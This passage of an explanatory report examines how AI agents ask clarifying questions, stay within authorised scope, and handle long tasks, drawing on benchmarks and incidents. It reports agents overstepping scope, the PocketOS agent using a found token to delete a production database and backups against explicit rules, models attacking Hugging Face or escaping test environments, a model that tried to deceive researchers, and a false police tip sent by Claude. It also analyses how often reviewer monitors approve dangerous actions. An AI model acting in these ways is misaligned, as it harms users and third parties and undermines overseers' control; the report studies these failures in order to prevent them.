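| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

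Asking questions recovered roughly half of the performance the models had lost. Three scores are 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that those models could solve with complete instructions. Half the incomplete tasks lacked critical information, so the table shows how much answers help when something important is missing. That is probably less common in ordinary requests.

With 100 tasks, one point is one task, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about six questions for each additional task it solved, and GPT-5.2 asked about fourteen. If each question took a person 5 minutes to answer, each additional success would take about 30 minutes of that person's time with Sonnet and 70 with GPT-5.2. If a failure takes an hour to fix, Sonnet's questions were worth asking on average and GPT-5.2's were not. This comparison is rough because the count covers three attempts at each task, and someone delegating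 a task normally wants only one.

GPT-5.2 asked too much by this measure, but it was the only model that gained much from asking during code repair, where its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of code repair runs and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On office work, asking raised every model's score by only 4 to 7 points. A model that judged each question by its value would presumably ask more about code than Sonnet did and less about office work than GPT-5.2, which asked in 87% of office runs.

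The researchers also used another language model to look for faults in the questions. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. The reviewing model flagged GPT-5.2 for unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any, and Gemini 3 Flash for asking too little in 31%.

Another experiment varied only a note about the user in Sonnet's instructions. When the note described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points compared with not asking. With no note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the note described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, so asking 80 more questions than with no note added only 2.3 points. A product can therefore influence how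 often an agent asks by telling it how busy the user is, and most of the benefit comes from a fairly small number of questions.

These scores are out of date because the models are all from late 2025, but the newer models in AM-Bench and *PersonaCUABench* still often failed to ask questions or asked about the wrong things.

### When an answer is still useful

The value of an answer also changes as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

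value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half of its actions went into making slides that depended on that information, an answer is worth at most half as much as it was at the beginning.

The researchers tested the idea on 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks. They stopped agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 80% when they had full instructions. Agents that learned it after 30% of the work solved 50% of tasks, and those that learned it after 70% did no better than those that never learned it (39% against 40%). Supplying a missing data source helped less. Agents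 solved 46% of tasks if they learned the source early, 36% if they learned it halfway through, and 33% if they never did.

These MCP-Atlas tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so an agent that began with the wrong tools soon used up much of its effort. Late answers were more useful in code repair, where agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still solved 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. The abstract's claim that answers past the midpoint leave agents worse off than never asking is too strong, because in code repair late information about goals, constraints and data sources was always better than none. A safer conclusion is that earlier answers are usually better, and that the harm from a late answer depends on how much work the agent would have to redo.

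Three models were free to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work, but they often asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although Sonnet asked less often than GPT-5.2, it completed 11% of sessions successfully, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet may have asked better questions, or it may have been better at the tasks.

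### Training agents to ask better questions

Simply telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work very well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models noticed an ambiguity but still asked poor questions, and agents invented missing values for a tool call instead of asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

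Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher score, or reward. It is hard to define a good question. Measuring the obvious reward, whether the agent completes the task, takes a great deal of computing because every trial question requires running a long task to the end. This reward also doesn't show which question helped.

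Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead rewarded questions that matter and that people can answer. They removed information from 700 software bug reports and feature requests, and the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated how much each type of information contributed to success. Details of the error, such as a crash message, seemed to matter most, although the margins of error overlapped.

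A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened version didn't. A user can answer a question like "Which Python version?", but "What is the optimal version?" requires a judgement they may not be able to make.

They used these results to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions before a separate agent starts work. Its reward was the average of four scores:

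- Non-redundancy, the share of questions that the report hadn't already answered.
- Diversity, which penalised repeated questions and generic templates.
- Answerability, the share of questions that the full report could answer.
- Relevance, which gave more credit for asking about the types of information that had mattered most.

The stages were scored in this order, and a set of questions that fell below the minimum at one stage received no credit for later stages. This prevented the model from scoring well on answerability by asking for facts it already had.

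The agent solved 22.4% of 250 incomplete reports without questions and 41.6% when given the full reports. Questions from GPT-5 raised its success to 35.6%, and questions from CLARITI raised it to 36.8%. CLARITI's lead was only three reports, but it asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Training CLARITI without the answerability score lowered success to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. Training it without the relevance score lowered success to 32.0%.

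Even after this training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions could be answered from the original report. A real user may know things the report left out, so the true share could be higher, but the result suggests that even a carefully trained model asks many questions that users can't answer. In one case, though, CLARITI correctly asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that couldn't be answered from the report.

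CLARITI asks before the work begins, but some gaps appear only when the agent acts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to step in after a tool call. If the result shows that something is missing, the model can ask the user a question before the agent continues. For example, a shop's database might return two orders when the customer mentioned only one.

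The reward measures how much the exchange helped the small model predict the user's true goal:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)].

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the text of the goal, and L is the length of that text in tokens. Dividing by L prevents long goals from having a larger effect than short ones. After 200 training steps, the model reached an average reward of 0.15, which means the exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable. A question that makes the goal harder to predict earns a negative reward, and asking nothing earns zero, so the model learns to stay silent when it has nothing useful to ask.

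The training depends on a strict simulated user that reveals information only when a question is specific and relevant. If the simulated user also answered vague questions, the model could earn a high reward by asking something like "Can you tell me more?"

The researchers trained the model on retail customer service and tested it on retail and airline tasks with five agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. When a larger model without this training asked the questions, it asked 2.6 per task and average success fell slightly, to 23.0%. The benefit varied between agents. For the agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2, both models raised success by just over 6 points, but the trained model asked 0.7 questions per task and the larger one asked 2.7.

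A separate test forced one agent to ask questions more often. Its success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, so asking too much can hurt the work as well as annoy the user.

Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, also rewards questions for making the right answer more probable. It adds a separate reward for correctly deciding whether to ask, based on whether the request was actually ambiguous. It measures the change in probability with a fixed reference model, whereas Deng and colleagues used the trained model itself.

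For companies that can't modify the model they use, and so can't train it, Matsnev wrote a prompt that separates two kinds of uncertainty. At each step, the agent rates its confidence in its next action and, separately, how much the request leaves open, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the second rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask the user a question. With only a single confidence score, an agent can't tell a difficult task from an unclear request, and only an unclear request calls for a question.

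Matsnev tested the prompt with five models on shopping and household tasks, about half of which had missing details. The measure was F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about incomplete requests. Average F1 was 0.46 on shopping tasks and 0.68 on household tasks, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for a prompt that asked for a single confidence score.

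This is a large improvement, but the starting point was very low. If half the requests are incomplete, an agent that asks about every request would score 0.67. On household tasks, the new prompt was therefore no better than always asking, and on shopping tasks it was worse. Agents using it also completed slightly fewer tasks across all the tests, 27.0% compared with 28.6%. GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of realistic website tasks fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev attributes this drop to the model spending effort on working out whether the request was clear instead of on the task. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty still seems sensible, but these results favour training agents to do it over prompting them to.

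### Asking without stopping

Asking a question takes up the person's time and can also delay the agent's work. If a manager takes two hours to reply and the agent does nothing in the meantime, the agent could miss its deadline over a simple question about format.

An agent can avoid much of this delay by continuing to work while it waits for an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model does this in Codex, the company's programming agent. The model fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome, then continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions.

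For the churn report, the agent could ask at nine o'clock whether the manager wants slides or a memo, then export the data, calculate churn and prepare the charts, which it would need for either format. If the manager hadn't replied by the time the charts were ready, the agent could begin the slides and note the assumption at the top of the draft. It should still wait for the manager before sending the report to the board, because that step is consequential.

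In Gulati and colleagues' formula, an answer keeps its full value until an action depends on it. By leaving the layout until last, the agent gives the manager more time to reply without making the reply less useful. Postponing the affected work is harder when the missing information affects nearly everything, such as which customers count as having left. The agent would have little useful work while it waited, so it should ask that question first and perhaps stop until it has an answer.

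The approach only works if the agent can correctly judge which steps depend on the reply and which decisions are consequential. OpenAI's announcement gives examples of the behaviour but no success rate for these judgements. An agent that wrongly thinks a step is independent may do hours of work that the reply makes useless, and one that treats every decision as consequential is no better than an agent that stops to wait.

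### Whether simulated users overstate the benefit

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users. They reply immediately and interruptions don't disrupt them, so the gains in these studies don't account for the time a person would spend answering questions. Simulated users may also be easier to work with than people in other ways.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on 165 airline and retail tasks, with 451 people and 31 simulators playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent look better than people did.

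Simulated customers tended to give more information at once than real ones, and to cooperate when the agent made a mistake. A real customer might say only that they need help with a return, while a simulated one would also give an email address and order number. Real customers were also less polite, and about 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users were unreliable substitutes for people.

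This doesn't prove that asking helps less with real people. Zhou and colleagues measured success over a whole conversation and didn't compare agents that could ask with agents that couldn't. If real users leave out more at the start, questions could be more valuable. LHAW's simulated user also refused to help with anything except the missing information, whereas a manager asked about slides might mention the rule on customer names too.

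For a single question, however, the existing tests probably overstate the benefit. LHAW's simulated user always has the missing information and a clear instruction to provide it, while a manager may misunderstand the question, answer only half of it or not know the answer. If only 60% of questions get a useful reply, asking about format is worth about 6.5 minutes instead of 11, which only just justifies a question that takes 5 minutes. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing customers, so the results may not apply to managers who know the work and care about the outcome. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold.

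### What to require of an agent's questions

A product should require an agent to search the sources it is allowed to use before it asks anything. The agent should ask about one decision at a time, in terms the person being asked can answer, and explain what it will do if it gets no reply. For the churn report, a good question would be, "I plan to use slides, like last quarter. Would you prefer a memo?" The manager can answer in one word, and the agent has a reasonable plan if the manager doesn't reply. The agent should use a default like this only for choices that are easy to reverse.

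An agent should ask questions about the goal before doing any work that depends on it, usually within the first few actions. Questions about data can wait until the agent has looked at what is available, but it should ask them before building a report around one source. If a tool later reveals a gap that the agent could not have foreseen, the agent should ask about it before taking the next step that depends on the answer.

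The agent should also group questions that arise at about the same time. Suppose the manager takes 4 minutes to switch away from other work and back, and 1 minute to answer each question. Three separate questions would take 15 minutes, while three in one message would take 7. Grouping also changes which questions are worth asking. An answer worth 2 minutes doesn't justify a 5-minute interruption, but it does justify an extra minute in a message the agent is already sending. The agent should still list the questions as separate items, because the manager could easily miss one if they were run together. It shouldn't delay an urgent question to group it with others if work that depends on the answer is about to begin.

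A test of these requirements should include both complete and incomplete requests, since an agent that asks about everything would otherwise score well. It should measure success on a single attempt and record how many questions the agent asked and how long real people took to answer them. An agent passes if its questions save people more time in rework than they take to answer, and if it never goes ahead with a consequential decision because nobody replied.

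## Staying within the authority given

An agent can know exactly what the manager wants, produce a churn report with correct figures, and still do damage along the way. Suppose the sales database lists some customers twice, which would distort the report. The agent might act on the wrong object by removing the duplicates from the live database instead of a copy. It might act too broadly by cleaning up every customer record when only last quarter's matter. Or it might delete an old export to make room for a new one, then learn that finance still needed it.

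The scope of a task is the set of objects and actions that the delegator has authorised. Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can restore the earlier state. Blast radius is how far the effects of a mistake spread. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet that forty other reports draw on has a wide blast radius but takes a minute to correct. Emailing one customer's payment details to the wrong person has a small blast radius but can't be undone. An action can be irreversible and still within scope, such as sending the board the finished report.

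Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways an agent oversteps while trying to help. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes steps the user wouldn't have approved, such as using a password it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared system exists only for testing. The company's internal log includes incidents in which one agent deleted code branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction and another tried to alter a live database that customers depend on. Greater ability doesn't necessarily reduce overeagerness, because a stronger agent may find a way around an error that might have stopped a weaker one.

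### What agents do when the target is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduced UnderSpecBench in July 2026 to measure how often agents overstep. The benchmark has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. Each request has 32 versions, which makes 2,208 prompts in all. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and two levels of blast radius. The clearest prompts name one specific object, while the vaguest refer to something like "the old one" when several objects fit. Only the wording changes, so the correct action is the same in all 32 versions.

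A program scored each run by comparing the system before and after, including its files, command logs and effects on other services. It checked the changes against a list of objects the agent should change and a list of objects it should leave alone. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. A run counted as a safe success if the agent made the intended change and no others.

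The agent crossed a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The higher range in the paper's abstract, 55.8–67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
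| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Which agent looks safest depends on whether violations are measured across all runs or only when the agent acts. When DeepSeek V4 acted, it overstepped no more often than the others, but it caused the most violations overall because it almost never stopped to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 was no less likely to overstep when it acted, but it caused fewer violations because it asked in about two fifths of runs.

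Vagueness about the target reduced safe success the most. Among runs in which the agents acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the prompt named the object to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Vagueness about the action lowered it from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what the user wants done with a system's only failed test server. But if there are four and the user wants one deleted, searching helps only if something in the system identifies the right one. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate and carried on.

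The agents were only slightly less likely to act when the stakes were high. They acted on 65.5% of prompts about a contained system and 64.0% of prompts about a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. A larger possible loss makes a question more valuable, so a careful agent would have stopped to ask much more often. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a vague target presents an obvious question ("which branch?"), while high stakes signal danger without pointing to any missing fact. They tested only two levels of stakes, so this comparison is weaker than the one for targets, but the difference was small for all five agents.

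How often agents exceeded their scope also varied with the type of system. On tasks that concerned a single bounded object, such as a branch or a build file, they did so in 14–38% of runs. The rate was 60% for tasks that control deployment and traffic and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services.

These percentages come from a stress test. The researchers switched off all confirmations, used models well behind the strongest of 2026, and did not fully specify the target in three quarters of the prompts. However, the effect of vague targets also appears in newer agents. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 128 operations tasks: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max. When a request named its target,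 the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in at most 3% of cases. When it gave only a range of ticket numbers and didn't say whose items to change, they did so in 31%, 75% and 31% of cases respectively.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Some of these companies cannot operate without the software, founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, it was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing.

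Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an agent that ran into a credentials problem, found an access token with broad permissions in local files, and sent a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups stored in the same volume were gone. Railway had not required anyone to confirm the request. It later helped recover the data.

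The agent was supposed to be working in staging but deleted a production volume, and deleting any volume was far too broad a response to a credential problem. Both errors were possible because the token, created for adding and removing web domains, could also delete production data. The backups were deleted too, so PocketOS had no quick way to undo the deletion, and the damage spread to the rental businesses that relied on its software.

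*Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites the case as an example of an instruction that failed to enforce the intended scope. But Particle.news reports that Crane shared a written explanation in which the agent admitted to guessing and to violating explicit rules against destructive actions. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a convincing account of its behaviour even if the account is false. Still, if those rules were in place, a clearer request might not have saved the database. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the loss much smaller, and a delay before deletion, which Railway has since added, would have given someone a chance to cancel it.

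### Approving every action

The most direct control is to make the harness wait for the user's approval before each risky action. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. But people who approve safe prompts all day may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

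Anthropic commissioned a study of whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so people probably catch more dangerous commands in their own work. But lower stakes don't explain why testers refused less often as the prompts accumulated.

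Claude Code users looked harder at larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about design rather than safety, but users had to read the plans to object to them. For the churn report, a manager would have a fair chance of noticing the problem if they saw "remove duplicates from the sales database" in a plan, but might well miss it in the thirtieth technical command they were asked to approve.

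### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can work freely but can't reach outside files or the network without permission. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't distinguish between contents that are in scope and contents that aren't, so if the only copy of the customer table is inside, the agent can still overwrite it.

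Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. For the churn report, the agent needs to read the billing system and the sales database and to write to a drafts folder. If it then mistakes the live database for a copy and tries to change it, it will get an error message and do no damage. But someone has to predict what a task needs, and permissions that are too narrow keep stopping the work, so people grant more than they should. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

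A harness can also make mistakes easier to reverse. The agent can make changes on a copy for a person to apply to the original, or move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside a project without any check because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. A recycle bin helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the files are permanently deleted, and none of these measures can take back information the agent has disclosed.

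### Having a second model review actions

Because people tire of approving actions and fixed limits are hard to set, developers have added a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode, Anthropic's version, is now the starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It lets harmless steps, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For riskier steps, the reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

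Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results the tools return. This stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. But the reviewer may lack information about what a command will affect. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't see whose job that is.

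OpenAI's Auto-review lets an agent act inside a sandbox without review and has a separate agent judge requests to go outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the working agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three. A person answering all 720 requests at ten seconds each would have needed two hours.

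Measured error rates for these reviewers vary enormously.

| Test | Reviewer | Bad actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of testers | Claude Code | 11% | – |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Claude Code | 7% | – |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Codex | 10% | 0.9% |
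| Operations tasks with vague requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Operations tasks with vague requests | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Operations tasks with vague requests | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

The first four rows come from the developers, who measured false alarms on separate samples of ordinary work. The last three come from Yang and colleagues. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that 11% of clearly dangerous commands still got through. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

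Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is evidence for auto mode, but people chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

### Why reviewers approve out-of-scope actions

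The developers mostly tested actions that look dangerous in themselves, such as leaking a password or wiping a disk. Yang and colleagues tested routine actions (cancelling a job, restarting a service or deleting old files) that are acceptable on some objects but not others. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. One user asked to have old files from a range of tickets deleted but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits, and the reviewer approved deleting a colleague's files.

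No reviewer can reliably enforce a rule it has never seen, so the 93% figure for Codex doesn't show that its reviewer is useless. Still, out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's, and users have to deal with the consequences.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and project. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the same reviewers. Misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to 20–26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. False alarms fell to 2–3%. The vague requests had caused both kinds of error because they left unclear which actions the user wanted.

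Stating the scope in a sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. However, an agent that goes out of scope on about 2% of tasks could still have a clean record over 128. The scope statements also came from the benchmark's answer key, and a manager writing one from memory would probably leave something out.

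Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. With the original requests, the usual model approved 77 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, and a more capable one approved 82. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to complete its reviews and the harness treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tests, it also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

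Seeing tool results helped reviewers once they knew the scope. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, reviewers that knew the rules but couldn't see tool results approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations. When they could see the results, and therefore who owned each job, they approved 4%. Hiding tool results protects the reviewer from instructions hidden in them, so a developer must weigh that protection against these errors. Passing on only verified facts, such as an object's owner and environment, might give most of the benefit with less of the risk.

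Reviewers still make some errors when they have full information. In one run, Codex's reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer identified the danger but accepted loosely related words as consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent treated that as permission to overwrite the shared history. A reviewer needs to decide whether the user authorised an action separately from how bad the outcome might be.

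### What developers found in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 happened while developers were testing or using their own models. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic then built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

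In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported in September that, without the safeguards customers get, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. On a separate set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. Adding Auto-review cut these rates to 4.3% and 1.8%, so most of Astra's errors still got past the reviewer.

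The improvement looks smaller in work closer to everyday use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety overview. On more than a quarter of the deliberately difficult office tasks in BARC-Bench, Astra crossed unstated boundaries in at least one of five attempts. An agent's authority is less clear when it handles a calendar that the whole company can see than when it runs a security exercise with a clearly authorised target.

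Good behaviour in one version of an agent also doesn't guarantee it in the next. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched that month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting that the model had failed to follow instructions in testing, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without help. An organisation that loosens an agent's permissions because of its record should therefore test it again when the model changes.

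In October, Anthropic described further episodes involving real websites, some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had run commands it shouldn't have, submitted real forms and collected public data despite restrictions, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic judged these episodes less severe than the earlier ones and notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

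These accounts don't show how often agents overstep, because the episodes come from a very large amount of testing and use. The police tip shows that even a small action can be irreversible. Submitting a form takes one click, but a detective who follows up a false lead can't get that time back.

### What to require of permissions

An agent should begin each task with only the access it needs to finish, using credentials that expire when the task ends. The harness should give the agent and any reviewer a short statement of scope. For the churn report, it could read: "Read the billing system and the sales database. Create files only in the manager's drafts folder. Contact nobody except the manager." Most of the statement can come from the organisation's default constraints. If a request to change or delete something could refer to several objects, the agent should ask which one before touching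 any of them.

When a step can be done reversibly, the agent should do it that way, for example by working on a copy, saving a draft, or archiving a file instead of deleting it. Backups should be kept where the agent can't reach them with any credential it can use.

Irreversible actions need a stricter rule, because even a good reviewer lets some dangerous actions through. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company delegates 2,500 tasks a week and the agent attempts something dangerous in one of every thousand. A reviewer that misses 17% of those attempts would allow about one every two to three weeks. The company will hardly notice if someone can reverse the action in ten minutes, but it could not tolerate a data leak every two to three weeks.

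The harness should hold every irreversible action that affects anything outside the agent's workspace until a person with the right authority confirms it. Neither the agent nor the reviewing model should be able to waive this. The request should state the exact objects and the consequence, such as "Send Churn-Q3.pdf to nine board members. You cannot recall it." These requests have to be rare, or people will approve them without reading them. If an agent's ordinary work produces dozens a day, the product needs to turn more actions into drafts or delay them, so that fewer take effect immediately.

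A test of these controls should include requests with both named and vague targets, and compare the state of the system before and after each run. The results should list missed violations and false alarms separately, along with what the reviewer knew about the scope. Any irreversible action taken without confirmation should count as a failure, whatever the average score. Even 300 tasks without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, so the harness has to block unconfirmed irreversible actions in a way that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

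## Finishing long work without correction

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but the manager still needs a finished churn report. Producing one might take 100 steps, such as exporting a table, matching customer records or drawing a chart. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error spoils the report. Without corrections, the chance of a good report is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

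If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of a good report rises to 90%. In general:

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

Here e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps.

| Agent | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no repairs | 37% | 0.7% |
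| 99.5% per step, no repairs | 61% | 8% |
| 99% per step, repairs nine errors in ten | 90% | 61% |

Even halving a model's error rate raises its success rate over 100 steps only to 61%. A model that repairs none of its errors would have to make a tenth as many to match an agent that repairs nine in ten. The advantage of repair grows with the length of the work.

### When errors are connected

Real steps are not independent. If the agent opens the wrong database at step 5, it can carry out the remaining 95 steps perfectly and still produce a wrong report. The formula also underestimates the chance of success because it counts small errors as failures, even those that leave the report usable, such as a misplaced chart label.

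Some tasks are also harder for an agent from beginning to end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

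An agent that fails may therefore lack something the task requires, in which case starting again won't help. The formula explains why long work is difficult, but it can't predict how often an agent will finish a particular job.

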